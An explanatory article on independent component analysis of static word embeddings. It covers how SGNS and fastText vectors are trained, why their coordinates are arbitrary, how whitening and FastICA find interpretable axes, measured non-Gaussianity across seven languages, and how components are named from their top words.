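# Independent component analysis of static word embeddings

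## Word vectors and why their coordinates mean nothing by themselves

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so a program can compare words by comparing their vectors. The individual numbers, or coordinates, are much harder to interpret, and nobody can say what the seventeenth coordinate of *ferrari* measures. Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method first developed to separate mixed signals, computes new coordinates from the old ones. People can interpret many of these as a topic or feature, such as cars, Italian or ships.

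These tables are called "static" because they give each word one fixed vector, whereas language models such as BERT compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the verb *run* and the noun *run*, which share one vector in a static embedding. It also notes that static embeddings are still used where models must be small and fast.

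### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Many of the embeddings in this literature are trained using skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a method in Google's word2vec software. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced SGNS. The method gives every word two vectors, a word vector u used when the word is the target and a context vector v used when it is a neighbour of another target word.

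Training moves through a large text one word at a time. Suppose the current word is *ferrari* and *engine* stands two places away. The program computes the inner product u·v of the two vectors: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns this score into a probability that the pair really occurred in the text. The program then draws k random words, scores each of them against *ferrari* in the same way, and adjusts all these vectors slightly so as to raise the quantity

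log σ(u·v) + log σ(−u·v₁) + … + log σ(−u·vₖ),

where v belongs to the real neighbour and v₁ to vₖ belong to the random words. The sum grows when the real pair scores high and the random pairs score low. Mikolov and colleagues suggest 5 to 20 random words for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They also skip many occurrences of very frequent words, because seeing *France* next to *the* teaches the model far less than seeing it next to *Paris*. Two words that keep the same company need high scores with the same context vectors, and so training pushes their word vectors together. Users normally keep the u vectors as the embedding and ignore the rest.

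SGNS treats *Tennis* and the German compound *Tischtennis* (table tennis) as unrelated symbols, whereas fastText, a method from Facebook's research laboratory, builds their vectors partly from the letter sequences they share. It marks the beginning and end of each word, assigns a vector to every sequence of three to six characters and to the whole word, and adds these up to get the word's vector (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, 2016). For *where*, the sequences of length three are *wh* with the start mark, *whe*, *her*, *ere*, and *re* with the end mark (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Everything else works as in SGNS. The gain is largest for grammar in languages with many word forms. On Czech analogies of the type *quick* is to *quickly* as *slow* is to *slowly*, accuracy rose from 52.8 to 77.8 percent. Analogies about meaning hardly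 improved in Czech and got worse in German.

A word vector usually has 300 coordinates. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained the public fastText vectors on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The Italian vocabulary from Common Crawl alone has more than ten million words. Most of these are rare forms and junk, so analysts keep only part of the vocabulary. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) kept 50,000 words per language, which gives a table of 50,000 rows and 300 columns for each language.

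### The freedom to change coordinates

Nothing in SGNS training refers to a single coordinate. The vectors enter the quantity above only through inner products, and many different sets of vectors have the same inner products. Take any invertible matrix M, that is, any linear change of coordinates that one can undo. Replace every word vector u by Mu and every context vector v by M⁻ᵀv, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed. Then

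(Mu)·(M⁻ᵀv) = uᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀv = uᵀv = u·v.

Every score stays the same, so the new vectors fit the text exactly as well as the old ones. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) make this point for word2vec and GloVe in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*.

As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose that training happened to produce readable word vectors, with "cars" as the first coordinate and "Italian" as the second. The table shows what happens to the meaning of these coordinates when we multiply the original vectors by the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), or instead rotate them by 45 degrees.

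| | Readable start | After M | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ferrari* (word) | (2, 2) | (4, 6) | (0, 2.83) |
| *toyota* (word) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| *pasta* (word) | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| *engine* (context) | (3, −1) | (7, −4) | (2.83, 1.41) |
| *rome* (context) | (−1, 2) | (−4, 3) | (−2.12, 0.71) |

The score of *ferrari* with *engine* is 2·3 + 2·(−1) = 4 at the start, 4·7 + 6·(−4) = 4 after M, and again 4 after the rotation. *Toyota* with *engine* gives 6 in all three columns, and *pasta* with *engine* gives −2. But the coordinates have lost their meaning. After M, *toyota* and *pasta* have the same first coordinate. After the rotation, *ferrari* has a first coordinate of zero, though it is both a car and Italian.

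Unlike the rotation, M changes the cosine of the angle between word vectors, which is the usual measure of how similar two words are. For *toyota* and *pasta* the cosine is 0 at the start and still 0 after the rotation, but M raises it to about 0.95. Carrington and colleagues base their argument on the fact that every invertible M leaves the training score unchanged, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines. One embedding may therefore seem better than another partly by luck, depending on which of the equally good solutions the training returned.

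In 300 dimensions, M has 90,000 entries, which can be chosen almost freely. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves that if we take as many words as there are dimensions, with linearly independent vectors, we can replace their vectors with any other linearly independent set, and some embedding will have exactly those vectors and the same likelihood on any data. Carrington and colleagues also show how to reduce this freedom. Let V be the matrix with one word per column, so that each row holds one coordinate across all words. If the rows must be orthogonal and have unit length (VVᵀ = I), only rotations and reflections remain. Whitening, the step that prepares data for ICA, imposes nearly the same condition, so ICA only has to choose the rotation.

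In practice, the coordinates depend on chance. Training starts from random numbers and improves them step by step, so two runs on the same text can produce quite different coordinates. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, concludes that a single dimension has no fixed interpretation.

The argument holds for fastText as Bojanowski and colleagues first built it, because multiplying the vector of every character sequence by M also multiplies their sum by M. The older vectors for 294 languages on fastText's *Wiki word vectors* page come from that model. The argument needs a qualification for the 157-language fastText vectors, which later studies of ICA use. According to fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages* page, these come from a variant that predicts a word from its surroundings and gives each position in those surroundings its own weights. The model multiplies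 a neighbour's vector by these weights coordinate by coordinate before adding the neighbours up. A matrix that mixes coordinates does not commute with that operation, so little more than reordering and rescaling the coordinates leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. Novotný, Štefánik and colleagues (2021) found in *When FastText Pays Attention* that the position weights in models of this type carry interpretable information about the grammatical properties of words. But the weights concern a neighbour's position and not what a text is about, so this finding does not show that a coordinate represents a topic such as cars.

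### What principal component analysis finds

If the given coordinates are arbitrary, an obvious remedy is to compute better ones from the word vectors themselves. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average vector and then finds the direction along which the words vary most. Each subsequent direction is the one with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the process continues until there are as many directions as dimensions. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and ordered by variance. Apart from their signs, they do not depend on any earlier rotation of the vectors.

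The leading principal components of word vectors do have a meaning. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined word2vec, GloVe and several other embeddings and found that the first two components track word frequency. They recommend removing the first few components, about three out of 300, and doing so mostly improved their scores on word similarity tests.

The top principal components also reflect part of speech. Musil trained embeddings of Czech words and correlated each component with the parts of speech. In vectors from one translation system, the first component separated verbs from nouns. In word2vec vectors trained on the Czech side of the same texts, this contrast appeared in the third to fifth components, where infinitives and modal verbs also formed separate clusters. A small neural network given only a Czech word's word2vec vector predicted its part of speech correctly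 95 percent of the time. But no single axis contains this information, and Xue and colleagues cite other work that found it scattered over many components.

PCA components after the first few are hard to interpret. Mu and Viswanath's finding that variance falls steeply over roughly the first ten of 300 components and then stays almost level suggests why. PCA chooses axes by variance alone, so it has little basis for choosing between directions with about the same variance. A direction for cars and a direction for Italian may both exist among them, but PCA is as likely to return two blends of the two. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022, revised 2024) offer the related explanation that PCA packs as much information as it can into as few components as possible and leaves mostly noise in the rest.

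### From mixed voices to words

ICA comes from a different problem, known as the cocktail party problem. Several people talk at once in a room, and several microphones record them. Each microphone picks up every voice, at a loudness that depends on its distance from the speaker. If s lists the sounds that the speakers make at some instant and x lists what the microphones record, then x = As, where the mixing matrix A holds the loudnesses. Someone who knew A could invert it and recover the voices. ICA estimates both A and s from the recordings alone, by assuming that the voices are statistically independent and that their distributions are not Gaussian. PCA can make the signals uncorrelated, but it cannot recover the voices, because many rotations of the signals are equally uncorrelated and only one, apart from the order and sign of the voices, separates the speakers.

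When the same idea is applied to words, each word corresponds to an instant of the recording, the 300 coordinates of its vector to the microphones, and the hidden features (how much the word has to do with cars, with Italy, with ships) to the speakers. The analogy is imperfect because the room really did contain speakers, while the hidden features may not exist in the same sense.

Researchers first used ICA on text to find the topics of documents. Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied it to words in *WordICA*, three years before word2vec appeared. They had no learned embeddings, so for each word they counted how often each common word in the corpus appeared directly next to it, then added one to each count and took the logarithm.

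Honkela and colleagues' first experiment was small enough to check by eye. They took 100 words from 4.9 million words of e-mail on a mailing list about neural networks, described each by the 2,000 most frequent words that could follow it, and extracted ten components. One component was strong for both singular and plural nouns, and a second was strong for plurals, so *model* scored on the first and *models* on both. *Psychology*, *neuroscience* and *science* shared an extra component for fields of study. *Will*, *can*, *may* and *should* had the highest values on a component for modal verbs. Other results were less clear. *Include* had middling values on several components, and the component for adjectives also contained *network* and *control*, probably because the e-mails had many phrases like "neural network society". Honkela and colleagues partly attributed the less clear results to the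 limit of ten components for 100 words.

The second experiment compared ICA with singular value decomposition (SVD), a way of factoring a table of numbers that is closely related to PCA and underlies latent semantic analysis, an older method of text analysis. Honkela and colleagues analysed 10,000 frequent words in 22 million words of books from Project Gutenberg, with the same 1,000 possible neighbours before and after each word. They compared the results with the part-of-speech tags that linguists had given these words in the Brown corpus, which fell into 58 categories. For each pair of categories, such as adjectives and verbs, they looked for the two components that best separated the two categories. A pair of components scored higher when adjectives lay far out along one axis and verbs far out along the other, and lower when words that were neither lay away from zero.

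ICA scored clearly higher than SVD at every number of components Honkela and colleagues tried, from about 20 to 80. With 60 components, the adjectives and verbs lay close to the two best ICA axes, while in the best SVD pair both groups lay diagonally across the plane. This is good evidence that ICA finds axes that match grammatical categories, but it doesn't show that ICA captures more information than SVD. ICA here rotates the SVD result, so the two sets of components contain the same information, and Honkela and colleagues say the methods are comparable when one uses all the components together.

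Most of the WordICA components are grammatical, while components such as cars and ships are topical. The width of the context probably explains much of the difference. Honkela and colleagues counted only the words directly beside the target, and they expected such narrow contexts to bring out syntax and wide ones subject matter. Later studies used vectors from models trained with wider contexts. Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional SGNS vectors with a ten-word window on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary proceedings. They then ran ICA on the vectors and tested how many of the components a person or a language model could interpret.

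Yamagiwa and colleagues identified only three earlier studies that had applied ICA to word embeddings, including Musil and Mareček's. Their own study was much broader. It used 300-dimensional SGNS vectors for English, fastText vectors for seven languages including Spanish and Japanese, vectors from BERT, and vectors that five image-recognition models compute for photographs. They ran ICA on each set separately and then looked for axes with the same meaning across the sets.

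## How independent component analysis chooses the axes

ICA takes a table X, with one word per row and one coordinate per column, and returns a table S of the same size whose columns are the components. S is a linear transformation of X, S = XB, so the task is to find the matrix B, which is 300-by-300 for 300-dimensional vectors. The software builds B from a whitening matrix A, which PCA supplies, and a rotation R, which ICA searches for.

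### Centring and whitening

The program first subtracts each column's average from that column, which centers the word vectors at zero. This only simplifies the calculation, as the tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains. The program can add the averages back at the end.

The program then computes the covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/n, where n is the number of words. PCA factors this matrix as Σ = UD²Uᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix D holds the standard deviation of the words along each of them. The whitened table is

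Z = XA, with A = UD⁻¹.

Multiplying by U turns the vectors to the principal axes, and dividing by D stretches or shrinks each axis until its variance is 1. The columns of Z are therefore uncorrelated and have equal variance, or in symbols ZᵀZ/n = I. (The letter A here stands for the whitening matrix, as in Yamagiwa and colleagues, and no longer for the mixing matrix of the cocktail party problem.)

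Hyvärinen and Oja remark that whitening solves half of the problem. B has 90,000 entries, whereas a rotation in 300 dimensions has only 300·299/2 = 44,850 free angles. With two dimensions, just one angle remains to be found. But covariances are no help in finding it. For any rotation R,

(ZR)ᵀ(ZR)/n = Rᵀ(ZᵀZ/n)R = RᵀR = I,

so every rotation of the whitened vectors is again white. To choose R, ICA needs some property of the data other than variances and covariances.

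### Why uncorrelated is weaker than independent

That property is independence. Two components y₁ and y₂ are independent if someone who knows a word's value on one of them learns nothing about its value on the other. Writing E for the average over all words, this means that

E[h₁(y₁)·h₂(y₂)] = E[h₁(y₁)]·E[h₂(y₂)]

for every pair of functions h₁ and h₂. For uncorrelated components the equation only has to hold when both functions leave the values as they are.

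Hyvärinen and Oja give an example of two components that are uncorrelated but not independent. Suppose that the pair (y₁, y₂) takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The product y₁y₂ is always zero and so are both averages, so the components are uncorrelated. They are not independent, because y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is 1 or −1. Their squares are correlated, since E[y₁²y₂²] is 0 but E[y₁²]·E[y₂²] is 1/4.

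If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, they land on (±0.71, ±0.71). All four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent, like two separate coin tosses. The covariances are the same before and after the rotation, but only the rotated points have independent coordinates. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that makes the components least dependent. Comon presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only "up to the second order", that is, only as far as variances and covariances are concerned.

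### The mixing model and its solution

The mixing model of the cocktail party problem also applies to word vectors. Since S = XB, we can write X = SB⁻¹, where B⁻¹ is the mixing matrix. Each row of B⁻¹ is a direction in the original space, and each word vector is a sum of these directions, weighted by the word's values on the components. The centred vector of *ferrari* would be its cars value times the cars direction, plus its Italian value times the Italian direction, plus small amounts of the other 298 directions. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) states this model for word embeddings. The model assumes that features are independent, which is only roughly true of real features of words.

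If the model holds and there are as many sources as coordinates, the data determine the mixing matrix, up to the order, scale and sign of the sources, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. This is Comon's theorem, as restated in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024). In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) trace the result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. They also give a short proof for sources with smooth densities, which takes only a few lines when there are two sources.

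Let s₁ and s₂ be the true sources, and let f₁ and f₂ be the logarithms of their probability densities. Suppose we rotate the sources by an angle θ and get y₁ and y₂, which happen to be independent as well. The densities of independent variables multiply, so their logarithms add, and the log density of the data is

f₁(y₁ cos θ − y₂ sin θ) + f₂(y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ).

Because y₁ and y₂ are independent too, this must equal some function of y₁ plus some function of y₂. Differentiating such a sum once by y₁ and once by y₂ gives zero. Doing the same to the expression above gives

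sin θ cos θ · (f₂″(s₂) − f₁″(s₁)) = 0

at every point. One possibility is that θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case y₁ and y₂ are simply the sources again, perhaps swapped or with a changed sign. Otherwise f₁″ and f₂″ must equal the same constant everywhere. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and that is the bell curve. So a wrong rotation can pass for a right one only if both sources are Gaussian.

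The failure is also visible in the geometry. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round and has no preferred axes. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument, based on the fact that means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. In 300 dimensions there are 45,150 distinct variances and covariances, but the mixing matrix has 90,000 entries. The difference, 44,850, is the number of angles that specify a rotation, so the rotation remains undetermined. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) notes that any spherical distribution, Gaussian or not, fixes the mixing only up to a rotation.

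A few Gaussian sources would not ruin the analysis of an embedding. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if two different mixtures of independent sources produce the same data, any direction that occurs in only one of the mixtures must belong to a Gaussian source. If 200 of 300 sources were non-Gaussian, the data would still determine their directions, and only the 100 Gaussian ones could be blended among themselves. Musil and Mareček note that when real data has fewer true sources than dimensions and the rest is noise, ICA still returns the full number of components, some of which contain only noise.

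The independence assumption can also be relaxed somewhat. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources that are only pairwise mean independent, meaning roughly that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. The axes can still be identified if the distributions are general enough in a technical sense. This matters for words because topics and grammatical features are unlikely to be fully independent.

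ICA doesn't determine the order, sign or scale of the components, so researchers set them by convention. Doubling a source and halving its direction in the mixing matrix leaves the data unchanged, so everyone sets the variance of each component to 1. To fix the sign, Yamagiwa and colleagues flip every component whose skewness is negative. They then sort the components from most to least skewed. *Axis Tour* (2024) instead orders them with Word Tour, a method that looks for the shortest round trip through a set of vectors, so that similar ones end up next to each other. Either way, the number of an axis doesn't indicate its importance, whereas PCA ranks its axes by variance. Musil and Mareček consider the lack of a ranking an advantage because it lets them treat a word as an unstructured set of features.

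### Finding the sources by their shape

ICA looks for the directions in which the words are least Gaussian. This is simpler than searching directly for independent components, which would mean comparing joint distributions in 300 dimensions. The method is based on the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable alone. A blend of cars and Italian should therefore look more Gaussian than cars or Italian separately, so looking for the least Gaussian directions is a way to separate them.

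To do this we need a measure of non-Gaussianity. For a component y with mean 0 and variance 1, the skewness is E[y³] and the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. Both are zero for a Gaussian distribution. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Forré shows that kurtosis measures how widely the values spread around the two points one standard deviation from the mean, which is more exact than the common description of it as a measure of heavy tails. It rises when values move away from those points, either outwards or towards the centre. A component has a large kurtosis if almost all words score near zero on it and a few score very high, because both groups are far from those points.

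Take two independent sources, "cars" and "Italian", each of which equals 3 for one word in ten and −1/3 for all others. The mean is 0.1·3 − 0.9/3 = 0 and the variance is 0.1·9 + 0.9/9 = 1. The average fourth power is 0.1·81 + 0.9/81 ≈ 8.11, so the excess kurtosis is about 5.11. Now consider an axis at an angle θ between the two, with the component y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. When we expand y⁴ and take the average, all terms with a single s₁ or s₂ vanish because the means are zero, leaving

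E[y⁴] = 8.11 cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + 8.11 sin⁴θ.

Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, we can write the 3 we subtract as 3 cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + 3 sin⁴θ. The middle terms cancel, and the excess kurtosis is 5.11(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). A similar calculation gives a skewness of 2.67(cos³θ + sin³θ).

| Angle between the axis and the "cars" source | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2.67 | 5.11 |
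| 15° | 1 | 2.45 | 4.47 |
| 30° | 1 | 2.07 | 3.19 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.89 | 2.56 |

The variance is the same at every angle, so PCA can't distinguish between them. The kurtosis falls to half its initial value at 45 degrees and rises to 5.11 at 90 degrees, where the axis coincides with "Italian". A program can therefore recover a source without any information about the sources by trying different angles and keeping the one with the highest kurtosis.

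The blended axes at 45 degrees would also be hard to interpret. On one of them, words that are both Italian and about cars score 4.24, while words that are only one of the two, such as *toyota* and *pasta*, all score 1.89. On the perpendicular axis, *toyota* and *pasta* lie at opposite ends, each 2.36 from zero, and *ferrari* lies at zero with all the words unrelated to either topic.

Excess kurtosis falls further as more sources are mixed. An axis that mixes 300 such sources in equal parts has an excess kurtosis of 5.11/300, or about 0.017, and its histogram would look like a bell curve.

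Forré proves that when the sources are independent and have variance 1, absolute kurtosis reaches its maximum only along the source, or sources, where it is largest. The other sources are at lower peaks. Hyvärinen and Oja note that each source has two peaks, one for each sign, and that a program can find all the sources by requiring each new component to be uncorrelated with those it has already found.

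### The log-cosh measure

Kurtosis makes the mathematics easy, but it has two weaknesses. First, it can be zero for a distribution that is far from Gaussian. Forré gives the example of a variable that equals 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise a or −a with equal probability. The second weakness, more serious in practice, is that a few extreme values can dominate kurtosis because it uses fourth powers. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single word with the value 30 adds 30⁴/50,000, or about 16, to the kurtosis of a component.

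Information theory offers a better measure. Entropy describes how unpredictable a variable is, and among all distributions with the same variance the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The difference between that maximum and the entropy of y, its negentropy J(y), is zero only if y is Gaussian. Negentropy also provides the exact link between non-Gaussianity and independence. Mutual information measures all the dependence among a set of variables, and for white components Hyvärinen and Oja derive

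mutual information = C − (J(y₁) + J(y₂) + … + J(y_d)),

where C is the same for every rotation. The rotation with the largest total non-Gaussianity is therefore also the one with the least dependence. This holds for any data, whether or not independent sources exist. If they do not, ICA still has a well-defined target, though the components it finds will remain partly dependent.

Estimating entropy from data is difficult, so programs use an approximation. They choose a function G, average G(y) over all words, and compare the result with its value for a standard Gaussian variable ν:

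J(y) ≈ constant × (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])².

Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can be the basis for such a measure, so we can choose one that outliers hardly affect. The usual choice is G(y) = log cosh y. It resembles y²/2 near zero but grows only like |y| for large values, so the word with the value 30 adds less than 0.001 to the average. The average is about 0.375 for a Gaussian variable. In the example with cars and Italian, it is 0.280 on the source axes and 0.341 on the blended axis where *toyota* and *pasta* meet, so the source axes are farther from the Gaussian value by this measure too.

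### FastICA step by step

FastICA is the algorithm that most studies of word embeddings use to search for the rotation. Let z be the whitened vector of a word and w a vector of length 1 that represents the current guess at an axis. The word's value on that axis is w·z. The program starts with a random w and repeats the update

w ← E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w, with g = tanh,

after which it rescales w to length 1. The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh. In each round the program computes every word's value on the axis, passes it through tanh, multiplies the word's vector by the result, and averages over the vocabulary. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a word far out on the axis has little more influence than one at a moderate distance. The program stops when the old and new w point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

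The update stops changing the direction of w once w points along a source, because g(w·z) then depends on that source alone. The other sources are independent of it and have mean zero, so their contributions to E[z g(w·z)] average to zero, leaving a vector along w.

The term with g′ makes the search fast. At an optimum, E[z g(w·z)] must equal some multiple of w, and the standard way to solve this equation is Newton's method. Newton's method would normally require inverting a 300-by-300 matrix, E[zzᵀ g′(w·z)], in every round. Hyvärinen and Oja replace this matrix with E[zzᵀ]·E[g′(w·z)]. Whitening has made E[zzᵀ] the identity matrix, so the inversion becomes division by a single number. Rearranging the result gives the update above.

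We can run it on the two-source example. Suppose that w starts 30 degrees away from the "cars" axis. In coordinates along the true sources, w is (0.866, 0.5), the average E[z g(w·z)] is (0.386, 0.342) and E[g′(w·z)] is 0.692. The update gives

(0.386 − 0.692·0.866, 0.342 − 0.692·0.5) ≈ (−0.214, −0.005).

This vector lies 1.3 degrees from the "cars" axis, with its sign reversed, and a second update brings it within a tenth of a degree.

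The program needs one vector w for each component. If the vectors were updated independently, many would converge to the same component, so FastICA makes them perpendicular to each other after every round. It can do this one component at a time, by subtracting from each new vector its projections onto the finished ones, which gives the earlier components priority. The symmetric version updates all the vectors together as the rows of a matrix W and then replaces W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, which treats all components equally. Once the rows have converged, Wᵀ is the rotation R, and S = ZR. Since the search starts from random vectors, a second run may return somewhat different components.

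Yamagiwa and colleagues used the version of FastICA in scikit-learn, a common Python library, with the log-cosh measure and up to 10,000 rounds. They judged that stopping earlier had very little effect, but their own figures give reason for caution. The score for how closely a component's top words belong together was 1.55 with a limit of 10,000 rounds and 1.42 with a limit of 100. Varimax, an older rotation method, scored 1.26, so the lower limit cut ICA's lead over it by almost half.

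FastICA averages over the rows of the table, so the choice of rows affects the axes. In the fastText experiments, each of the 50,000 words counted once. For the English SGNS vectors, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew 100,000 words at random in proportion to their frequency, then added more until the table contained 30,000 different words, so a frequent word could fill many rows. They had compared several weightings and found that those closest to actual word frequency did best when only a word's largest components were kept. Weighting by frequency makes ICA look for features that are unusual in running text rather than among word types.

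### What the rotation leaves unchanged

Rotations preserve cosines, as the example with *toyota* and *pasta* showed, and they preserve inner products too. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the whitened vectors of two words, written as rows, their inner product after the rotation is

(zᵢR)(zⱼR)ᵀ = zᵢRRᵀzⱼᵀ = zᵢzⱼᵀ,

the same as before. As in the WordICA experiments, ICA therefore adds no information, and any method that relies only on similarities between words will give identical results with PCA and ICA coordinates. What changes is how well a person can read the individual columns.

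Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whitened SGNS vectors using PCA, ICA, varimax and a fourth method that whitens without rotating. With all 300 components, the four methods had the same average scores. Their average accuracy was 0.54 on 14 analogy tasks, where the right word had to be among the ten nearest. On six sets of word pairs, their average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.45.

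Whitening does change the inner products, because it gives directions with little variance as much weight as the rest. In the same tests, the unwhitened vectors scored higher, with 0.62 on the analogies and 0.48 on the similarity ratings. A user who wants readable axes without this loss can apply ICA's rotation to the principal components without rescaling them, which gives XUR. The result has the same inner products as the centred original vectors, but its columns are generally correlated and therefore not independent.

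### How non-Gaussian word vectors are

ICA can choose axes for word vectors only because they do not form a round Gaussian cloud after whitening. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the skewness and excess kurtosis of all 300 components for fastText vectors in seven languages, after flipping signs to make every skewness positive.

| Language | Mean skewness | Median skewness | Mean excess kurtosis | Median excess kurtosis |
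|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.25 | 1.84 | 129.63 | 30.12 |
| Spanish | 2.50 | 1.84 | 54.43 | 24.18 |
| Russian | 2.49 | 1.75 | 48.65 | 22.63 |
| Arabic | 2.06 | 1.50 | 57.03 | 23.58 |
| Japanese | 2.13 | 1.88 | 58.38 | 21.31 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 1.01 | 35.70 | 20.08 |
| Chinese | 1.38 | 1.34 | 15.62 | 11.84 |

Every component in every language had a positive excess kurtosis. To judge the size of these values, we can compare them with those of sources that are either on or off. A source that is on for one word in ten has an excess kurtosis of 5.11. To reach the English median of 30.12, it would have to be on for only about one word in 35, and to reach the Chinese median of 11.84, about one in 17. But an on-off source with an excess kurtosis of 30 would have a skewness of nearly 6, while the median skewness in English is 1.84. Most components must therefore have graded values, or some words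 with strongly negative scores.

The means are far above the medians, especially in English, because a minority of components have very high kurtosis. Single words can strongly affect kurtosis, so the medians are safer for comparing languages. English still has the highest median kurtosis and Chinese by far the lowest, but Japanese has slightly higher median skewness than English. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether the differences come from the languages or from how the vectors were trained. A corpus with more junk web text might produce more extreme components in any language.

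ICA searches for non-Gaussian axes, and with few data points and many dimensions it will find them in any data, because some direction always looks unusual by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues reply that 50,000 words are many data points for 300 dimensions, and a rough calculation supports them. In Gaussian data of that size, a typical whitened vector has a length of about √300 ≈ 17.3. An axis pointed at one word would give that word a value of 17.3 and add 17.3⁴/50,000, or about 1.8, to the kurtosis. The measured median kurtoses are between six and seventeen times as large.

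PCA and ICA coordinates describe the same cloud of points, but in the English SGNS vectors the ICA axes were far more non-Gaussian than the PCA axes. Scatterplots show the cloud with long spikes, and the ICA axes run along them. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) plots the tenth and twentieth axes of each method. The ICA plot has spikes of words for "biology" and "stars", while the PCA plot has no such shape. Yamagiwa and colleagues also coloured the words by frequency and saw no pronounced frequency pattern on the ICA axes, although the leading PCA axes mostly reflect frequency.

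## How a component is read as a meaning

FastICA returns components without names. People name a component by looking at the words with the highest values on it and asking what those words have in common. Several choices made beforehand affect which words appear at the top.

### From a column of numbers to a label

The first choice is each component's sign. When the signs are set so that every component has positive skewness, the words with the most extreme values, such as car words on a component for cars, usually lie on the positive side. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore interpret each component only by the words with the highest values.

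They then divide each word's row by its length, so every word vector has length 1. Suppose one word has the value 6 on a component and a vector of length 30, while another has the value 5 and a vector of length 10. Before the division, the first word ranks higher, although the component accounts for only 4 percent of its squared length, against 25 percent for the second. After the division, the values are 0.2 and 0.5, and the second word ranks higher.

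Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, found this problem in a component of GloVe vectors, which are fitted to counts of how often words occur near each other. Among the words with the highest values on that component, those with longer vectors tended to have even higher values on other components. Dividing each vector by its length removed this effect. The division is done after ICA, so it changes how people read the components but not the axes themselves.

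The last step is to sort the words by their value on the component and choose a name for it. In the 2023 study, Yamagiwa and colleagues named each component after its top word, written in square brackets. Component 16, with *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles* among its top words, became [dishes], and component 26, with *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*, became [cars]. In the 2024 study, they read the ten highest words and looked for a term that covers them. They named one component [spectrum] because its top words include *light*, *ultraviolet*, *infrared* and *sunlight*.

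Labelling a component with its top word requires no judgement, but the label can mislead. *Axis Tour* prints the five highest words for all 300 components of a GloVe embedding, and one list is *order*, *neuroptera*, *boletales*, *svu*, *poverelle*. Neuroptera is an order of insects, Boletales is an order of fungi, and *SVU* is a spin-off of the television series *Law & Order*. These words occur near *order* but have no meaning in common. Another component has *south*, *korean*, *korea*, *dakotans* and *carolinians*. The labels [order] and [south] would look as plausible as [cars], and a reader can tell only from the longer lists that these components reflect a shared neighbouring word.

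For some components no label works at all. One GloVe component starts with *prolegs*, *grij*, *macul*, *rambusch* and *yr.ago*.

### Which words go into the analysis

Yamagiwa and colleagues weighted the English SGNS vectors by word frequency. They started from text8, a corpus of 17 million words from Wikipedia, and dropped every word that occurs fewer than ten times, which left 47,134 different words. They then made 100,000 random draws from these. The draws produced only 14,942 different words, so they added one row for each of the 15,058 most frequent remaining words. The final table had 115,058 rows for 30,000 different words.

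*The* makes up about 6 percent of ordinary English text, so it would fill some 6,000 rows, as many as 6,000 of the added words combined. The weighting also moves the zero point, because centring subtracts the average over rows. A value of zero on a component therefore means roughly the average for running text, not for the dictionary.

Frequency and its 3/4 power did best among the weightings Yamagiwa and colleagues compared, and they chose plain frequency because it is easier to implement.

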